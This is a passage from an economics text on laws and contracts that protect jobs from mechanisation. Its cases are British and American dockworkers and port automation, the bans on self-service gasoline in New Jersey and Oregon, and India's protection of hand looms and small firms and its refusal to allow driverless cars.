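In Britain, the law protected dockers. Employers had traditionally hired men by the half-day from crowds at the dock gates. Under the National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947, only registered dockers could do dock work in the ports it covered. Unions and employers had equal votes on the boards that controlled registration and dismissal, and men who reported for work but found none received a minimum payment.

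The scheme became more protective as containers reduced the need for dockers. Employers gave registered men permanent jobs in 1967. In 1972 dockers held a national strike, largely because firms were using workers outside the scheme to pack containers at inland depots. The settlement offered better severance pay and made compulsory dismissal almost impossible. If an employer closed, others had to take on its men.

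Containers still came to Britain, but often to ports where the scheme did not apply. From early 1968, the dockers' union refused to work a new container berth at Tilbury, near London, for about two years, and ships went elsewhere. Felixstowe, which was left out of the scheme in 1947 because it was too small, became the country's largest container port. Its deep water and good position opposite Rotterdam also contributed to its success.

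Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the National Dock Labour Scheme in July 1989, despite a strike to save it, and offered redundant dockers up to £35,000 each. By then the number of registered dockers had fallen from more than 70,000 in the scheme's early years to fewer than 10,000. Like the West Country weavers who resisted the spinning jenny, the dockers could delay new machinery where they worked but could not stop trade from moving elsewhere.

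### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

On 1 October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned three days later with a provisional pay rise of 62% over six years, but without an agreement on automation. Port operators wanted more remotely operated cranes, while the union had said it would accept neither full nor partial automation. President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders in December and sided with them. The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it the following month, as Schuler (2025) reports in *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*. Trump responded that "slowing down automation, just a little bit, is an OK thing to do".

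The top basic wage rose from $39 an hour to $45, backdated to October 2024, and reaches $63 in October 2029. Workers who joined in the first two years began at $27 and need four years of at least 800 hours each to reach the top rate.

The contract bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships, as well as fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It allows other machines under several conditions.

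An employer must notify the union before buying the equipment and then negotiate with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, after which it goes to binding arbitration. The union can therefore delay a partly automated machine for several months but cannot block it permanently. A terminal that installs technology in breach of these rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

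The most important machines are rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle stacks of containers in the yard. An operator may run a new one remotely but must control its movements when it serves ships and trucks. When a terminal serves both at once, it needs at least one operator for each new crane. The union wanted this minimum, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, because cranes at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, made part of each move by themselves, and employers could assign several to one worker. The rule covers only cranes installed after the contract, so the Bayonne cranes may keep their existing staffing.

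An early report in Fortune (2025), citing an unnamed source, said the deal would require ports to hire new workers when they added technology. The contract contains no such general requirement. Employers must agree staffing levels with the union and identify any new work that the machines create, but that work may provide fewer jobs than the machines remove. *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) quotes the union's president, Harold Daggett, as claiming "full protections against automation". That overstates what he won, especially given the union's earlier opposition to partial automation.

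Pay has since risen on schedule, to a top rate of $54 in October 2026, and starting pay for new workers has risen to $30. After the vote, the employers' group, USMX, turned to completing the local agreements that largely determine staffing. The two sides also promised to develop a reliable way to audit the jobs that technology creates, without which neither can show whether the contract's protections are working.

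### Whether automated terminals are more productive

Employers defend the new cranes partly by arguing that they save space. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after it installed rail-mounted cranes. USMX adds that hours worked rose in proportion. If so, the terminal needed about as much labour per container as before, and the gain came from using land better rather than from saving labour. That would still be valuable in a crowded port.

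For *Port Infrastructure* (2024), the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, interviewed 34 organisations, including port authorities, terminal operators, unions and equipment makers. It found too little research to draw broad conclusions about the effects of automation, and no usable data. Most of those interviewed thought the technology could increase capacity. But one American and one foreign operator said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Automated equipment could also break down more often, and remote cranes might stop in rain or fog that a person in the cab could see through.

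One American operator, which had rebuilt an old terminal over ten years, reported that the terminal had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the country. It employed fewer longshoremen and more skilled technicians, yet its total labour costs had risen, partly because it handled more cargo. These are the company's own claims, but they fit the West Coast experience after 1960, when growth in cargo at first hid much of the loss of dock jobs.

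The GAO found more agreement about simpler systems, such as gates that read a truck's details automatically. The ten largest American ports all had them by 2023, but only four had automated equipment for moving containers. Nine of the ten foreign ports the GAO examined had such equipment. One Rotterdam terminal began automating in the early 1990s, about twenty years before Los Angeles.

Union contracts account for part of that gap. Some operators avoided automated equipment because they expected resistance, and minimum crew requirements reduced the savings for others. But the equipment is also expensive. A few operators expected it to take ten to twenty years or more to pay for itself, and one person interviewed estimated that a terminal needed at least 2.5 to 3 million standard twenty-foot containers a year to justify the cost. Most American ports handle fewer. Foreign ports such as Singapore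 also move many containers directly from one ship to another, which is easier to automate than loading trucks and trains.

Employers on the Pacific coast already have permission to automate, as the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) pointed out when it defended a plan to automate a Los Angeles terminal. Yet only three of the twelve container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated by early 2024. If labour rules were the main obstacle to automation, more of the other nine would probably have done so.

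Unions often cite a 2023 study by the Centre for Innovation in Transport in Barcelona, which concluded that fully automated terminals are no more productive than traditional ones. Two international dockworkers' federations paid for the study, according to SAGCD-ILA's *IDC-ITF Commissioned Study Reveals Automation Does Not Produce Greater Port Productivity* (2023). Employers can cite a World Bank index in which no American port reached the top 50 in 2023, but the union disputed what people inferred from it, according to Schuler's *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify* (2024). The index compares the time ships spend in port, so it cannot isolate the effect of automation.

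### The rival studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach

In 2022 both sides in the Pacific coast labour negotiations published research on the first two automated terminals in Southern California. The employers commissioned Michael Nacht and Larry Henry's *Terminal Automation in Southern California*. The union commissioned a study from the Economic Roundtable, a nonprofit research organisation, and the trade publication SupplyChainBrain reported the study's main result. California's legislature had separately ordered an inquiry that led to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024).

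| Study | Who paid or commissioned it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nacht and Henry (2022) | Pacific Maritime Association, for the employers | Dockworkers' paid hours grew faster at the automated terminals than at the others |
| Economic Roundtable (2022) | ILWU, the dockworkers' union | Automation eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs |
| UCLA Labor Center (2024) | A California state agency, under a 2020 law | Operators and union representatives both doubted that automation was more efficient |

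The first two findings can both be true. Suppose a terminal uses 100 hours of labour to move its cargo, and automation cuts this to 80. If cargo then grows by 40%, the terminal will use 112 hours. The employers can correctly report that hours rose by 12%, and the union can reply that the larger volume would have taken 140 hours with conventional equipment, so automation removed 28 hours of work.

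The fairer comparison depends on where the extra cargo came from. If the terminal had run out of space and could not have grown without automation, the union's 140 hours would never have existed. If the cargo came from a neighbouring terminal, dockers there lost work that the employers' figure leaves out. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* adds that a general rise or fall in trade may affect jobs more than the machines do.

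Container volume at the two ports grew by more than 30% between 2015 and 2021, while the registered union workforce grew by 11.2%, according to Pacific Maritime Association data reproduced by the UCLA Labor Center. Most terminals had not automated, so machines cannot account for the whole difference. Some of the extra work may have gone to the ports' casual workers.

More than 10,000 people in the two ports work as casuals. They take whatever shifts remain and often wait years for registration. They cannot vote in the union and receive no medical benefits. If automation reduces the need for labour, they are likely to lose shifts before any registered longshoreman loses his job, just as the B men bore more of the burden in the 1960s.

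## Bans on self-service gasoline in New Jersey and Oregon

Bans on self-service gasoline were harder to escape than dockers' restrictions on new machinery in their own port. Shippers could use another port, but few drivers will go far out of their way to save a few cents a gallon. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. Oregon began to relax its ban in 2015, and New Jersey still enforces its ban.

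Self-service only partly saves labour, because drivers do some of the attendants' former work unpaid. Attendants are affected in the same way as if a machine had replaced them.

The two bans give unusually clean evidence of what such a rule does. Stations everywhere sell nearly the same product, in measured gallons, at a posted price. Both laws also date from a time when hardly any drivers served themselves, so legislators were not reacting to the later spread of self-service. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) notes that 23 states barred self-service in 1968. By 1992 self-service accounted for close to 80% of gasoline sales nationwide, and only New Jersey and Oregon still banned it. One weakness of the comparison is that these two states chose to keep their bans when others dropped them, and they may have differed from the rest in other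 ways too.

### Where the bans came from

In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and undercut his competitors, according to Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament*. Later accounts say he charged three cents a gallon less, and that his rivals turned to the legislature after gunfire failed to close his station. The resulting Retail Gasoline Dispensing Safety Act allowed only attendants to pump gasoline. Its stated reason, as quoted by CBS News, was the "fire hazards directly associated with dispensing fuel", with no mention of competition.

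Fear of price competition remained a motive for decades, but the owners who felt it changed. *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes the 1940s campaign as one by large, established stations against a small one. Later, the ban's defenders were independent dealers who feared the big oil companies. A speaker at a New Jersey Legislature hearing said dealers saw self-service as something the oil companies wanted. He added that full service in New Jersey probably cost only a penny or two a gallon more than self-service across the border in Pennsylvania.

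Oregon's legislators gave employment as a reason from the start. East Oregonian's *Q&A* (2023) lists it alongside the training needed to dispense gasoline safely and the difficulty elderly or disabled people might have pumping their own. The statute came to include other reasons, according to a summary by Oregon Legislature staff, such as that full service tends to cost much more in states that also allow self-service. In 1982 Oregonians rejected repeal by 597,970 votes to 440,824.

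The safety argument for the bans weakened as pumps improved. In 1988 a New Jersey legislator asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about four bills to allow self-service. In reply, FTC staff (1988) cited nozzles that shut off automatically, hoses that break away if a car drives off, and pumps that a cashier must switch on. The National Fire Protection Association, whose standards underlie most local fire codes, had dropped its opposition to self-service in the early 1970s. The staff also telephoned nine insurers and found that none charged self-service stations more for fire insurance. Two charged about 30% more for liability insurance, mainly because customers might hurt themselves after getting out of their cars.

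### What the bans did to prices and jobs

Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated how much gasoline New Jersey and Oregon would have sold through self-service without the bans. They then found that the bans raised retail margins, which are roughly the difference between the pump price and what the station paid for the gasoline, by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. That is about 30 to 50 cents on a typical purchase of 10.5 gallons.

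The bans also slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores. They did little to protect smaller, independent outlets, although supporters had named this as an aim.

The best source on the bans' effect on employment is Basker, Foster and Klimek's *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017). It uses the Census of Retail Trade, in which American stations report their staff, pumps and sales every five years, and covers about a third of all stations in 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. Self-service's share was under 5% where a ban applied and 70% elsewhere, so the bans almost entirely prevented it.

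The census counts a station's employees but does not record which of them pump gasoline. Basker and colleagues therefore estimated how many more people a station employed for each extra gallon it sold, separately for full service and self-service. They accounted for convenience stores, repair shops, ownership and the station's age, and compared each station with itself in other census years. Many stations had reported rounded sales figures, which would have made the estimate less accurate, so the researchers used the number of pumps of each kind to correct for this.

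They found that a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants for full service and three for self-service. For a pump dispensing 92,600 gallons, the average at stations offering both, the labour needed fell from 0.525 of a worker to 0.405, a saving of 0.12. The paper's conclusion gives the saving as about 0.4, which does not match this calculation but is close to the labour a self-service pump still requires.

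Self-service spread further where labour was more expensive. Basker and colleagues compared stations within the same state and found that a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with a self-service share about three to five percentage points higher. Between 1979 and 1992, the share of American gas-station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from about 46% to 27%, while in a small sample from New Jersey and Oregon it rose from 43% to 60%.

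Even so, total employment at places selling gasoline grew from 721,300 in 1977 to 817,263 in 1992, while their number fell from 151,661 to 128,339. Stations had become larger, stayed open longer and replaced repair shops with convenience stores. Some pump attendants who lost their jobs may have become cashiers, although the figures don't follow individual workers.

### A rough cost per job

These two studies, combined with the FTC's figure for gasoline sales, give a rough estimate of how much New Jersey's ban cost buyers per year for each attendant's job it saved.

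| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline sold in New Jersey in 1986 | FTC figure | 3.5 billion gallons |
| Extra cost to buyers | 3 to 5 cents on each gallon | $105 million to $175 million |
| Sales that would have moved to self-service | 80%, the national share in 1992 | 2.8 billion gallons |
| Attendants' jobs kept | 0.12 of a job for every 92,600 gallons | about 3,630 |
| Cost to buyers per job kept | extra cost divided by jobs | $29,000 to $48,000 a year |

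The average gas-station worker earned about $14,000 a year in 1992 dollars, so buyers paid roughly two to three and a half times that wage for each job the bans kept.

The least certain part of the estimate is the share of sales that would have moved to self-service without the ban. In five north-eastern areas that allowed self-service, including Philadelphia and Long Island, its average share was 59%. At that share, the ban kept only about 2,680 jobs, and each cost buyers $39,000 to $65,000. The inputs also come from different years, and the stations in the employment study were larger than average.

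The attendants' jobs may not all be a net gain. If the ban kept out convenience stores, it also kept out cashiers' jobs, and the cost per job actually added would be higher than the table suggests. Politicians' figures overstate the number of jobs at stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pump-your-own gas?* (2015) put the number of attendants in New Jersey at more than 10,000, but repeal would not remove all of those jobs because self-service stations need staff too.

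The FTC staff estimated a much higher total, $348 million a year, or about $130,000 for each of 2,680 jobs. They assumed that 59% of New Jersey's gasoline would be self-service and would cost nearly 17 cents a gallon less, the gap between full-service and self-service prices in the five areas. But the price gap is a poor measure of what attendants cost. Basker and colleagues calculated that switching a pump to self-service saved a station about $1,680 a year in wages but lost it $5,740 to $10,740 in revenue from higher full-service prices. Stations that offered both seem to have charged drivers who disliked pumping far more than it cost to serve them. The FTC's most cautious estimate, $131 million, falls within the range in the table.

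The cost to the whole economy was smaller than the cost to buyers. Wages for the 3,630 attendants would have come to about $51 million, or 29% to 48% of the cost to buyers. Some of the rest was probably profit for station owners, which is a transfer rather than a loss, and some may have covered the higher costs of stations that had no shop to share their overheads. If drivers placed no value on being served, and the attendants could have earned the same elsewhere, the wages alone would be a waste of $14,000 a job. Any value drivers placed on staying in the car reduces that figure.

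### Oregon relaxes its ban

Oregon changed its law because rural stations couldn't find enough staff. Marie Dodds of the motorists' association AAA told Jefferson Public Radio (2023) that drivers were being stranded in small towns where the station had closed for the night. In 2015 the state allowed self-service between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. in counties with fewer than 40,000 residents. A 2017 law removed the time limit in small eastern counties.

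This gave economists a second test, half a century after most states had begun to repeal their bans. Melo (2024), in *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, studied the counties where full self-service began in 2018, using daily station prices from the price-comparison site GasBuddy for 2016 to 2019 and controlling for county unemployment, poverty and income. Prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon in the affected counties, or about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, according to Reason's *Study*.

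The result is close to Johnson and Romeo's, although the two studies used different data and methods. But rural stations may be a poor guide to New Jersey, because an attendant at a quiet station serves fewer cars, so removing him saves more per gallon. China, India and Brazil also ban self-service, but Melo (2023) notes in *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* that none of them has changed its policy in a way that would let economists measure the effect.

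A bill to extend self-service throughout Oregon failed in 2022, but Governor Tina Kotek signed another on 4 August 2023, and it took effect immediately. In 16 populous counties, stations may make up to half their pumps self-service but must have an attendant on duty. In the other 20 counties, drivers may serve themselves whether or not an attendant is there. Missoula Current reports that stations must charge the same price for both kinds of service.

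The single-price requirement limits what the change can show. A station in Portland cannot offer a discount for self-service and must still pay an attendant, so it saves less and has less to pass on to customers. Dodds defended the single price as fair to people who can't easily pump their own gasoline, and told the *East Oregonian* (*AAA*, 2023) that the old ban had not been a significant factor in prices. This claim is compatible with Melo's estimate, since a difference of 4 cents is easy to miss when prices move by more than that for other reasons. The Knee Regulatory Research Center makes the same point about the Oregon data, which show no clear change in price. Economists do not appear to have published a study of the 2023 law's effect on prices or on attendants' jobs.

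### New Jersey keeps its attendants

New Jersey is now the only state that bans drivers from pumping their own gasoline. It has about 7,000 attendants, who earn around $16 an hour. Fines, which inspectors impose mainly on stations, range from $50 to $250 for a first offence and are $500 for each later one.

Mancur Olson's theory of small, organised groups explains the origin of New Jersey's ban better than its survival. The dealers' trade association has dropped its long opposition to self-service. Its director, Sal Risalvato, told WHYY in *Gas station trade group dropping opposition to self-serve gas in NJ* that the oil companies his members had feared have largely left the retail business. The New Jersey State AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, campaigns for the ban on behalf of attendants and disabled drivers, but says that few or no attendants belong to a union.

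Most New Jersey voters, however, support the ban. FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026) reports that 64% of the 1,211 registered voters surveyed that June supported it and 24% opposed it, almost the same as in 2012. Support was 74% among women and 56% among men, and slightly higher among voters aged 30 and under than among those over 65. The pollsters advised some caution because they had reached people only by text message and had asked the question as filler in an experiment on another subject.

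Support for self-service in New Jersey depends partly on how the question is asked. In March 2022 the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Something New Jerseyans Can Agree On* found that 73% preferred to have their gasoline pumped for them, and 22% did not. Its director, Ashley Koning, cautioned in a Rutgers University statement that this did not mean people opposed having a choice. A Monmouth University poll soon afterwards found that a majority favoured allowing self-service as long as stations also kept full service, according to InsiderNJ's *Monmouth Poll*. Only 21% expected self-service to make gasoline cheaper, WPG Talk Radio reports.

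Voters who like being served have a reason to prefer the ban to a law that allows both full service and self-service. Under the ban, full service costs them perhaps 3 to 5 cents a gallon, because every station provides it and none can charge extra for it. In neighbouring areas that allowed both, the FTC staff found that full service cost about 17 cents a gallon more than self-service. Under the ban, drivers who would be willing to pump their own gasoline pay part of the cost of serving the others.

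Legislators defend the ban mainly as a way to save jobs. In late 2025 New Jersey Assembly speaker Craig Coughlin said that repeal would cost "thousands and thousands of jobs" and that he would never bring a bill to a vote, according to Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*. A bill in the 2026–2027 session, S1047, would let drivers choose between self-service and full service. Its main safeguard, according to LegiPlex, is that stations with more than four dispensers would still have to offer full service during set hours.

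## India's protection of hand looms, small workshops and drivers

India began protecting labour-intensive work in the 1950s. Most of its people then lived by farming and many had too little to do for much of the year, whereas New Jersey's gasoline attendants live in a rich state with many other employers. Indian governments limited what textile mills could weave, and from 1967 they let only small firms make certain goods. More recently, the transport minister has refused to allow driverless cars. These measures restrict machines and large firms instead of imports, so they affect mechanisation more directly than a tariff does.

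### The planners' argument

India's Second Five-Year Plan, which began in 1956, put much of the government's investment into steel, machinery and other heavy industry. These industries employed few people for the money invested in them. The planners therefore wanted small workshops and households, which needed little equipment, to supply more of the country's consumer goods. A government committee under the economist D. G. Karve had recommended in 1955 that hand looms, not mills, should meet most of the growth in demand for cloth. One of its aims was to avoid further technological unemployment in the village industries.

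Some invented figures illustrate the argument for protecting hand looms. Suppose the government has 1 million rupees to spend on weaving. A mill needs 10,000 rupees of equipment for each weaver, so the money employs 100 people. If each weaves 60 metres a day, they make 6,000 metres. A hand loom costs 500 rupees, so the same money equips 2,000 weavers, who make 5 metres a day each, or 10,000 metres in all. If these weavers would otherwise be idle, the hand looms give the country more cloth and 1,900 more jobs.

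In the stocking town described earlier, a machine reduced total income only if the displaced knitters' new pay averaged less than a third of their old pay. Indian planners believed that many village weavers would earn less than that if displaced, because there was so little other work.

The case for hand looms weakens over a longer period. If each weaver, in the mill or at home, consumes the value of 4 metres of cloth a day, and we ignore the cost of yarn, the hand weavers produce a surplus of 2,000 metres a day and the mill 5,600. If the surplus pays for new equipment, the mill can expand almost three times as fast, and it may eventually employ more people than the hand looms. The planners chose immediate jobs over later growth, which they hoped heavy industry would supply.

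### Mills, power looms and hand looms

India's government gave hand weavers a good deal of help, whereas Lancashire's cotton weavers received almost none when they asked Parliament for it in 1808. In 1950 the Indian government reserved some kinds of cloth for hand weavers, including certain bordered saris. From 1953 a tax on mill cloth paid for aid to hand spinning and weaving. From 1956 mills could add looms only in special cases, mainly to produce for export.

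The mills lost ground mostly to small sheds of power looms, which are mechanical looms driven by a motor. An owner could run a handful of them, often bought second-hand from a mill. Sheds were supposed to have permits, but many owners installed looms without them, and the government repeatedly legalised looms it had failed to stop. The sheds paid lower wages than the mills and less tax on their cloth, and many were small enough to escape the factory laws.

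In the early 1950s mills wove roughly three-quarters of India's cotton cloth. By the mid-2000s they wove less than a twentieth of all the country's cloth, while power looms wove about three-fifths and hand looms a little over a tenth. Knitted fabric made up most of the rest. The limits on the mills' looms do not explain the whole decline, because the mills had other troubles, including a long strike in Bombay that began in 1982.

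The hand looms survived, and by official figures they wove several times as much cloth in the 2000s as in the 1950s. It is hard to tell whether they would have done so without protection. The figures probably overstate their output, because the government estimated it from sales of yarn in hanks, the loose coils that hand weavers use, and some of that yarn went to power-loom owners.

In 1985 the government abandoned its limits on mill capacity, but a new law reserved 22 types of cloth for hand looms. Legal challenges delayed enforcement until the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1993, and the government later cut the list to 11. The law remained hard to enforce because inspectors had to find illegally made cloth in many thousands of small sheds.

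The limits on mills therefore moved much of the weaving from large mills to small sheds rather than keeping it as hand work. These sheds used older machines and could seldom afford modern ones. The limits slowed the spread of the best looms more than the replacement of hand weavers.

### Products only small firms could make

In 1967 the government applied the same idea to manufacturing in general by reserving 47 products for small firms. By 1996 the list had more than 1,000. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) traces this policy to the belief that small, labour-intensive firms could absorb surplus workers. The only criterion official documents gave for choosing a product was that small firms could make it. An expert committee later called the choices "arbitrary".

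The definition of a small firm originally included a limit on its workforce. The government dropped that limit in 1960, and from 1966 it defined small firms by the original cost of their plant and machinery. A workshop could hire as many people as it liked without losing its right to make a reserved product, but it could not buy machines beyond the ceiling. The ceiling was 750,000 rupees in 1966 and 10 million in 1999. Because it was a fixed sum, rising prices reduced the number of new machines a firm could buy between revisions.

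Large firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but only up to their existing output. They could expand, and other large firms could enter, only if they promised to export most of what they made. Small firms that outgrew the ceiling could get a licence to continue at the same level of production, so successful workshops had good reason not to grow.

India opened much of its economy to foreign trade in 1991, and small firms then had to compete with imports that large Indian firms could not match at home. Customers also wanted better goods, which were harder to make with little equipment. In 1997 the government began removing products from the list reserved for small firms. It removed about 100 to 250 a year from 2003 to 2008 and the last in 2015.

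### What happened when the protection ended

Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison used this gradual removal to test whether the list had created jobs. They followed registered factories in the government's yearly industrial survey from 2000 to 2007. The survey covered about 30,000 factories in a typical year, and 26% of those surveyed in 2000 made at least one reserved product. They compared each factory before and after its product left the list, using factories whose products had not changed status to account for general trends.

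The results depended on how much machinery a factory had before the change, and on whether it had already made the product.

| Factory | Change in employment | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Already made the product, machinery below the ceiling | down 6% | down 6% |
| Already made the product, machinery above the ceiling | up 4% | up 5% |
| New to the product, machinery below the ceiling | no clear change | up 27% |
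| New to the product, machinery above the ceiling | up 14% | up 17% |

The smallest and oldest factories lost the most jobs. Among factories that already made a reserved product, those just under the investment ceiling increased their investment in machinery most, which is strong evidence that the rule had held them back. New entrants of every size did well, perhaps because even small firms had been reluctant to enter a trade in which they could not grow.

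In choosing which products to remove, the government's committee considered, among other things, whether recent innovation had made a product harder for small firms to manufacture, and such products might have grown faster anyway. Martin and colleagues checked for unusual growth before removal and found none. They also ran 100 trials in which they gave false removal dates to randomly chosen products, and found a significant effect on employment in only four, about as many as chance would produce.

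A factory that takes up a new product may simply move workers from an old one, so growth in particular factories does not show whether total employment rose. The researchers therefore compared 339 districts, measuring each district's exposure as the share of its factory workers in 2000 who made products that later left the list. Districts with more exposure gained more jobs, and the average exposure of 7.6% was associated with a 6% rise in factory employment. Average wages rose in the affected factories, but this could reflect better pay for the same workers or a shift towards more skilled ones.

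The national gain may have been smaller than 6%. A district tended to do worse when its neighbours were more exposed, probably because work and workers moved to them. The estimates imply a gain of only about 2.5% for an average district whose neighbours were equally exposed. The estimate of the neighbours' effect on employment is imprecise, but their effect on output was statistically significant and as large as the district's own gain.

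A bigger doubt concerns household workshops and other unregistered businesses, which employ most of India's manufacturing workers. Martin and colleagues examined separate surveys of these businesses from 2000 and 2005 and found no significant effect on their employment. But the estimate was negative, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial loss. Because these businesses employed so many more people than factories did, a modest percentage fall could have cancelled the gain in factory jobs. The researchers suggest that some of these workers may have moved into factories, in which case their new jobs would have been better than their old ones but would not have added to total employment.

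When India removed a product from the list reserved for small firms, the capital that factories used to make it rose by about 45% and the number of workers by about 50%. The ceiling on investment had held back hiring in registered factories as well as mechanisation, because firms that could not buy equipment did not expand.

### The output lost

Manuel García-Santana and Josep Pijoan-Mas estimated the cost of the restrictions to the whole economy with a model in which people differ in management talent. Without restrictions, better managers run larger firms. A cap on machinery prevents this in the restricted trades, so some of the most able managers go into unrestricted ones. This reduces the damage because their skill is still used, but it leaves the restricted trades with many small firms run by weaker managers.

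García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas (2014), in *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors*, fitted the model to Indian factories as of 2001. They calculated that abolishing the list would raise output per worker by 6.8% in manufacturing and 2% across the economy. Total factor productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by 2% in manufacturing and 0.75% overall. Much of the remaining gain would come from firms installing more equipment.

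These are large effects for a small sector. *Small Scale Reservation Laws and the Misallocation of Talent* (Pijoan-Mas and Garcia-Santana, 2011), an earlier version of the study, put the restricted trades at 12% of manufacturing and 3% of national output. It also estimated a gain of 9.8% in manufacturing output per worker, so the result depends on how the researchers set up the model. Models of this kind normally assume that everyone has work. They can measure the output lost to the restrictions when labour is scarce, but the planners defended the restrictions on the assumption that labour was plentiful.

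The 2% is a loss to the economy, not a transfer. The studies find no net gain in jobs, because the list protected jobs in small, old factories but kept at least as many from being created in other factories. The loss per job saved therefore can't be calculated as it can for a tariff.

Neither estimate directly measures what buyers lost. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2026), in *When Protection Ends*, note that economists know little about how withdrawing such policies affects the prices, quality and variety of goods, and they use India's list to study these effects.

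### Village incomes, women's work and craft

Supporters of protection could accept most of this and still object that a district may gain factory jobs while its village weavers gain nothing. The factory may be a long bus ride away, and its manager may prefer younger workers. A family that farms a small plot can weave at home between harvests and still earn something when the crop fails. In this view, protection insures people whom the state has few other ways of reaching.

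The argument for protecting hand looms is strongest for women, who make up most of the hand-loom workforce. Weaving and winding yarn at home can fit around childcare, and many families would not let a daughter or wife travel to a factory. A woman whose hand loom falls idle may stop earning altogether, and factory surveys would not record the loss.

But much of this work pays very little, and some pays nothing. Martin and colleagues left wages out of their analysis of unregistered workshops because so many relied on unpaid relatives. A rule that keeps a loom in use does not by itself raise the weaver's earnings, and it raises the price of cloth, which poor families also buy. Since 2006 India has guaranteed rural households a number of days of paid public work each year. This also creates work, but taxpayers fund it and nobody has to give up a better machine.

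Another reason to protect hand looms is to preserve craft skills. Some patterned silks and saris depend on skills that take years to learn and may be lost for good if the trade shrinks too far. Cheap power-loom copies sold as handmade make this more likely, because buyers who would pay for handmade cloth cannot identify it. This justifies stopping the deception, which a label can do without a ban on copies. India has certified hand-loom cloth with a mark since 2006. However, a label helps only weavers whose cloth is distinctive, and many make plain cloth that a machine can match.

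### Driverless cars

In July 2017, Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, applied the planners' reasoning to self-driving cars. "We won't allow any technology that takes away jobs," he said, according to Dezeen's *India will ban self-driving cars to protect jobs*. He also complained that taxi platforms such as Ola and Uber already made money from Indian drivers' skills and might make more by replacing them, according to Scroll.in's *Self-driving cars will not be allowed in India*.

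In the same 2017 remarks he said that India needed 2.2 million more commercial drivers and would train 500,000 in five years. A shortage of drivers weakens the case for a ban, since driverless vehicles could fill vacancies before they took anyone's job. UC Davis' *Does It Make Sense For India To Ban Driverless Cars?* called the fear of job losses understandable but questioned whether an outright ban made sense.

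Gadkari has repeated the refusal several times. In December 2023 he said he would "never allow" driverless cars, according to Business Today's *Driverless cars will never come to India* (2023), and he estimated that 7 to 8 million jobs were at risk. The Kashmir Monitor's *No autonomous cars in India* reports his view that they suit only "countries with small populations".

The minister's figure is lower than the number of people who drive for a living. Surya and TR (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing from PRS Legislative Research in Delhi, use the national labour survey to estimate that about 15 million people, or 3% of the workforce, drive two-, three- and four-wheeled vehicles commercially. Another 1% drive trucks and buses. But these jobs would not all disappear at once, though the minister implied they would, because a driverless car costs more than an ordinary one and saves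 little where drivers earn little. English farmers with plenty of cheap labour were slow to buy threshing machines for the same reason.

The refusal has probably done India little harm so far, but the harm would grow if self-driving vehicles became cheap and proved safer on Indian roads. Surya and TR note that 73% of India's road accidents in 2022 involved speeding. They also cite the American operator Waymo, which reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Indian streets are harder for such vehicles because of potholes, stray animals and unpredictable traffic. *Self-Driving on Indian Roads* describes local start-ups that were developing vehicles for these conditions and testing them on public roads.

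The ban on driverless cars should be easier to enforce than the limits on power looms, because looms can be hidden in sheds but a taxi fleet has to run on public roads. The ban appears to rest on the minister's policy rather than a specific statute. Surya and TR list six laws that might need amending even if he changed his mind, including the one that governs vehicle registration and driver licensing.

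Gadkari's refusal to allow driverless cars still seems to hold in December 2026. He repeated it at a road safety event in September 2025, saying that drivers' jobs came before the technology (Jha, *Transport Minister Nitin Gadkari Says He Won't Allow Driverless Cars In India*, 2025). He was still transport minister in November 2026, when he urged the states to let people offer app-based rides on their own motorcycles, which he presented as a source of jobs (The New Indian Express, *Gadkari presses states to legalise app-based rides on private motorcycles*, 2026).

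Meanwhile his government has been making it easier to automate parts of driving. In June 2026 it stopped requiring licences for the radio spectrum that car radar and connected cars use. The change could also help future self-driving cars, according to Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology* (2026). A draft rule in August would require vehicles to exchange safety data with one another by October 2028, according to The Week's *Forget E20, Gadkari now wants cars that talk to each other* (2026).

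Draft cybersecurity rules, also from June, set their earliest deadlines for vehicles at Level 3 of automation and above, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). A Level 3 car can drive itself in some conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when the car signals. The government is therefore preparing for cars that do much of the driving, although the minister insists on keeping drivers.

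## Why voters answer job losses with demands for tariffs

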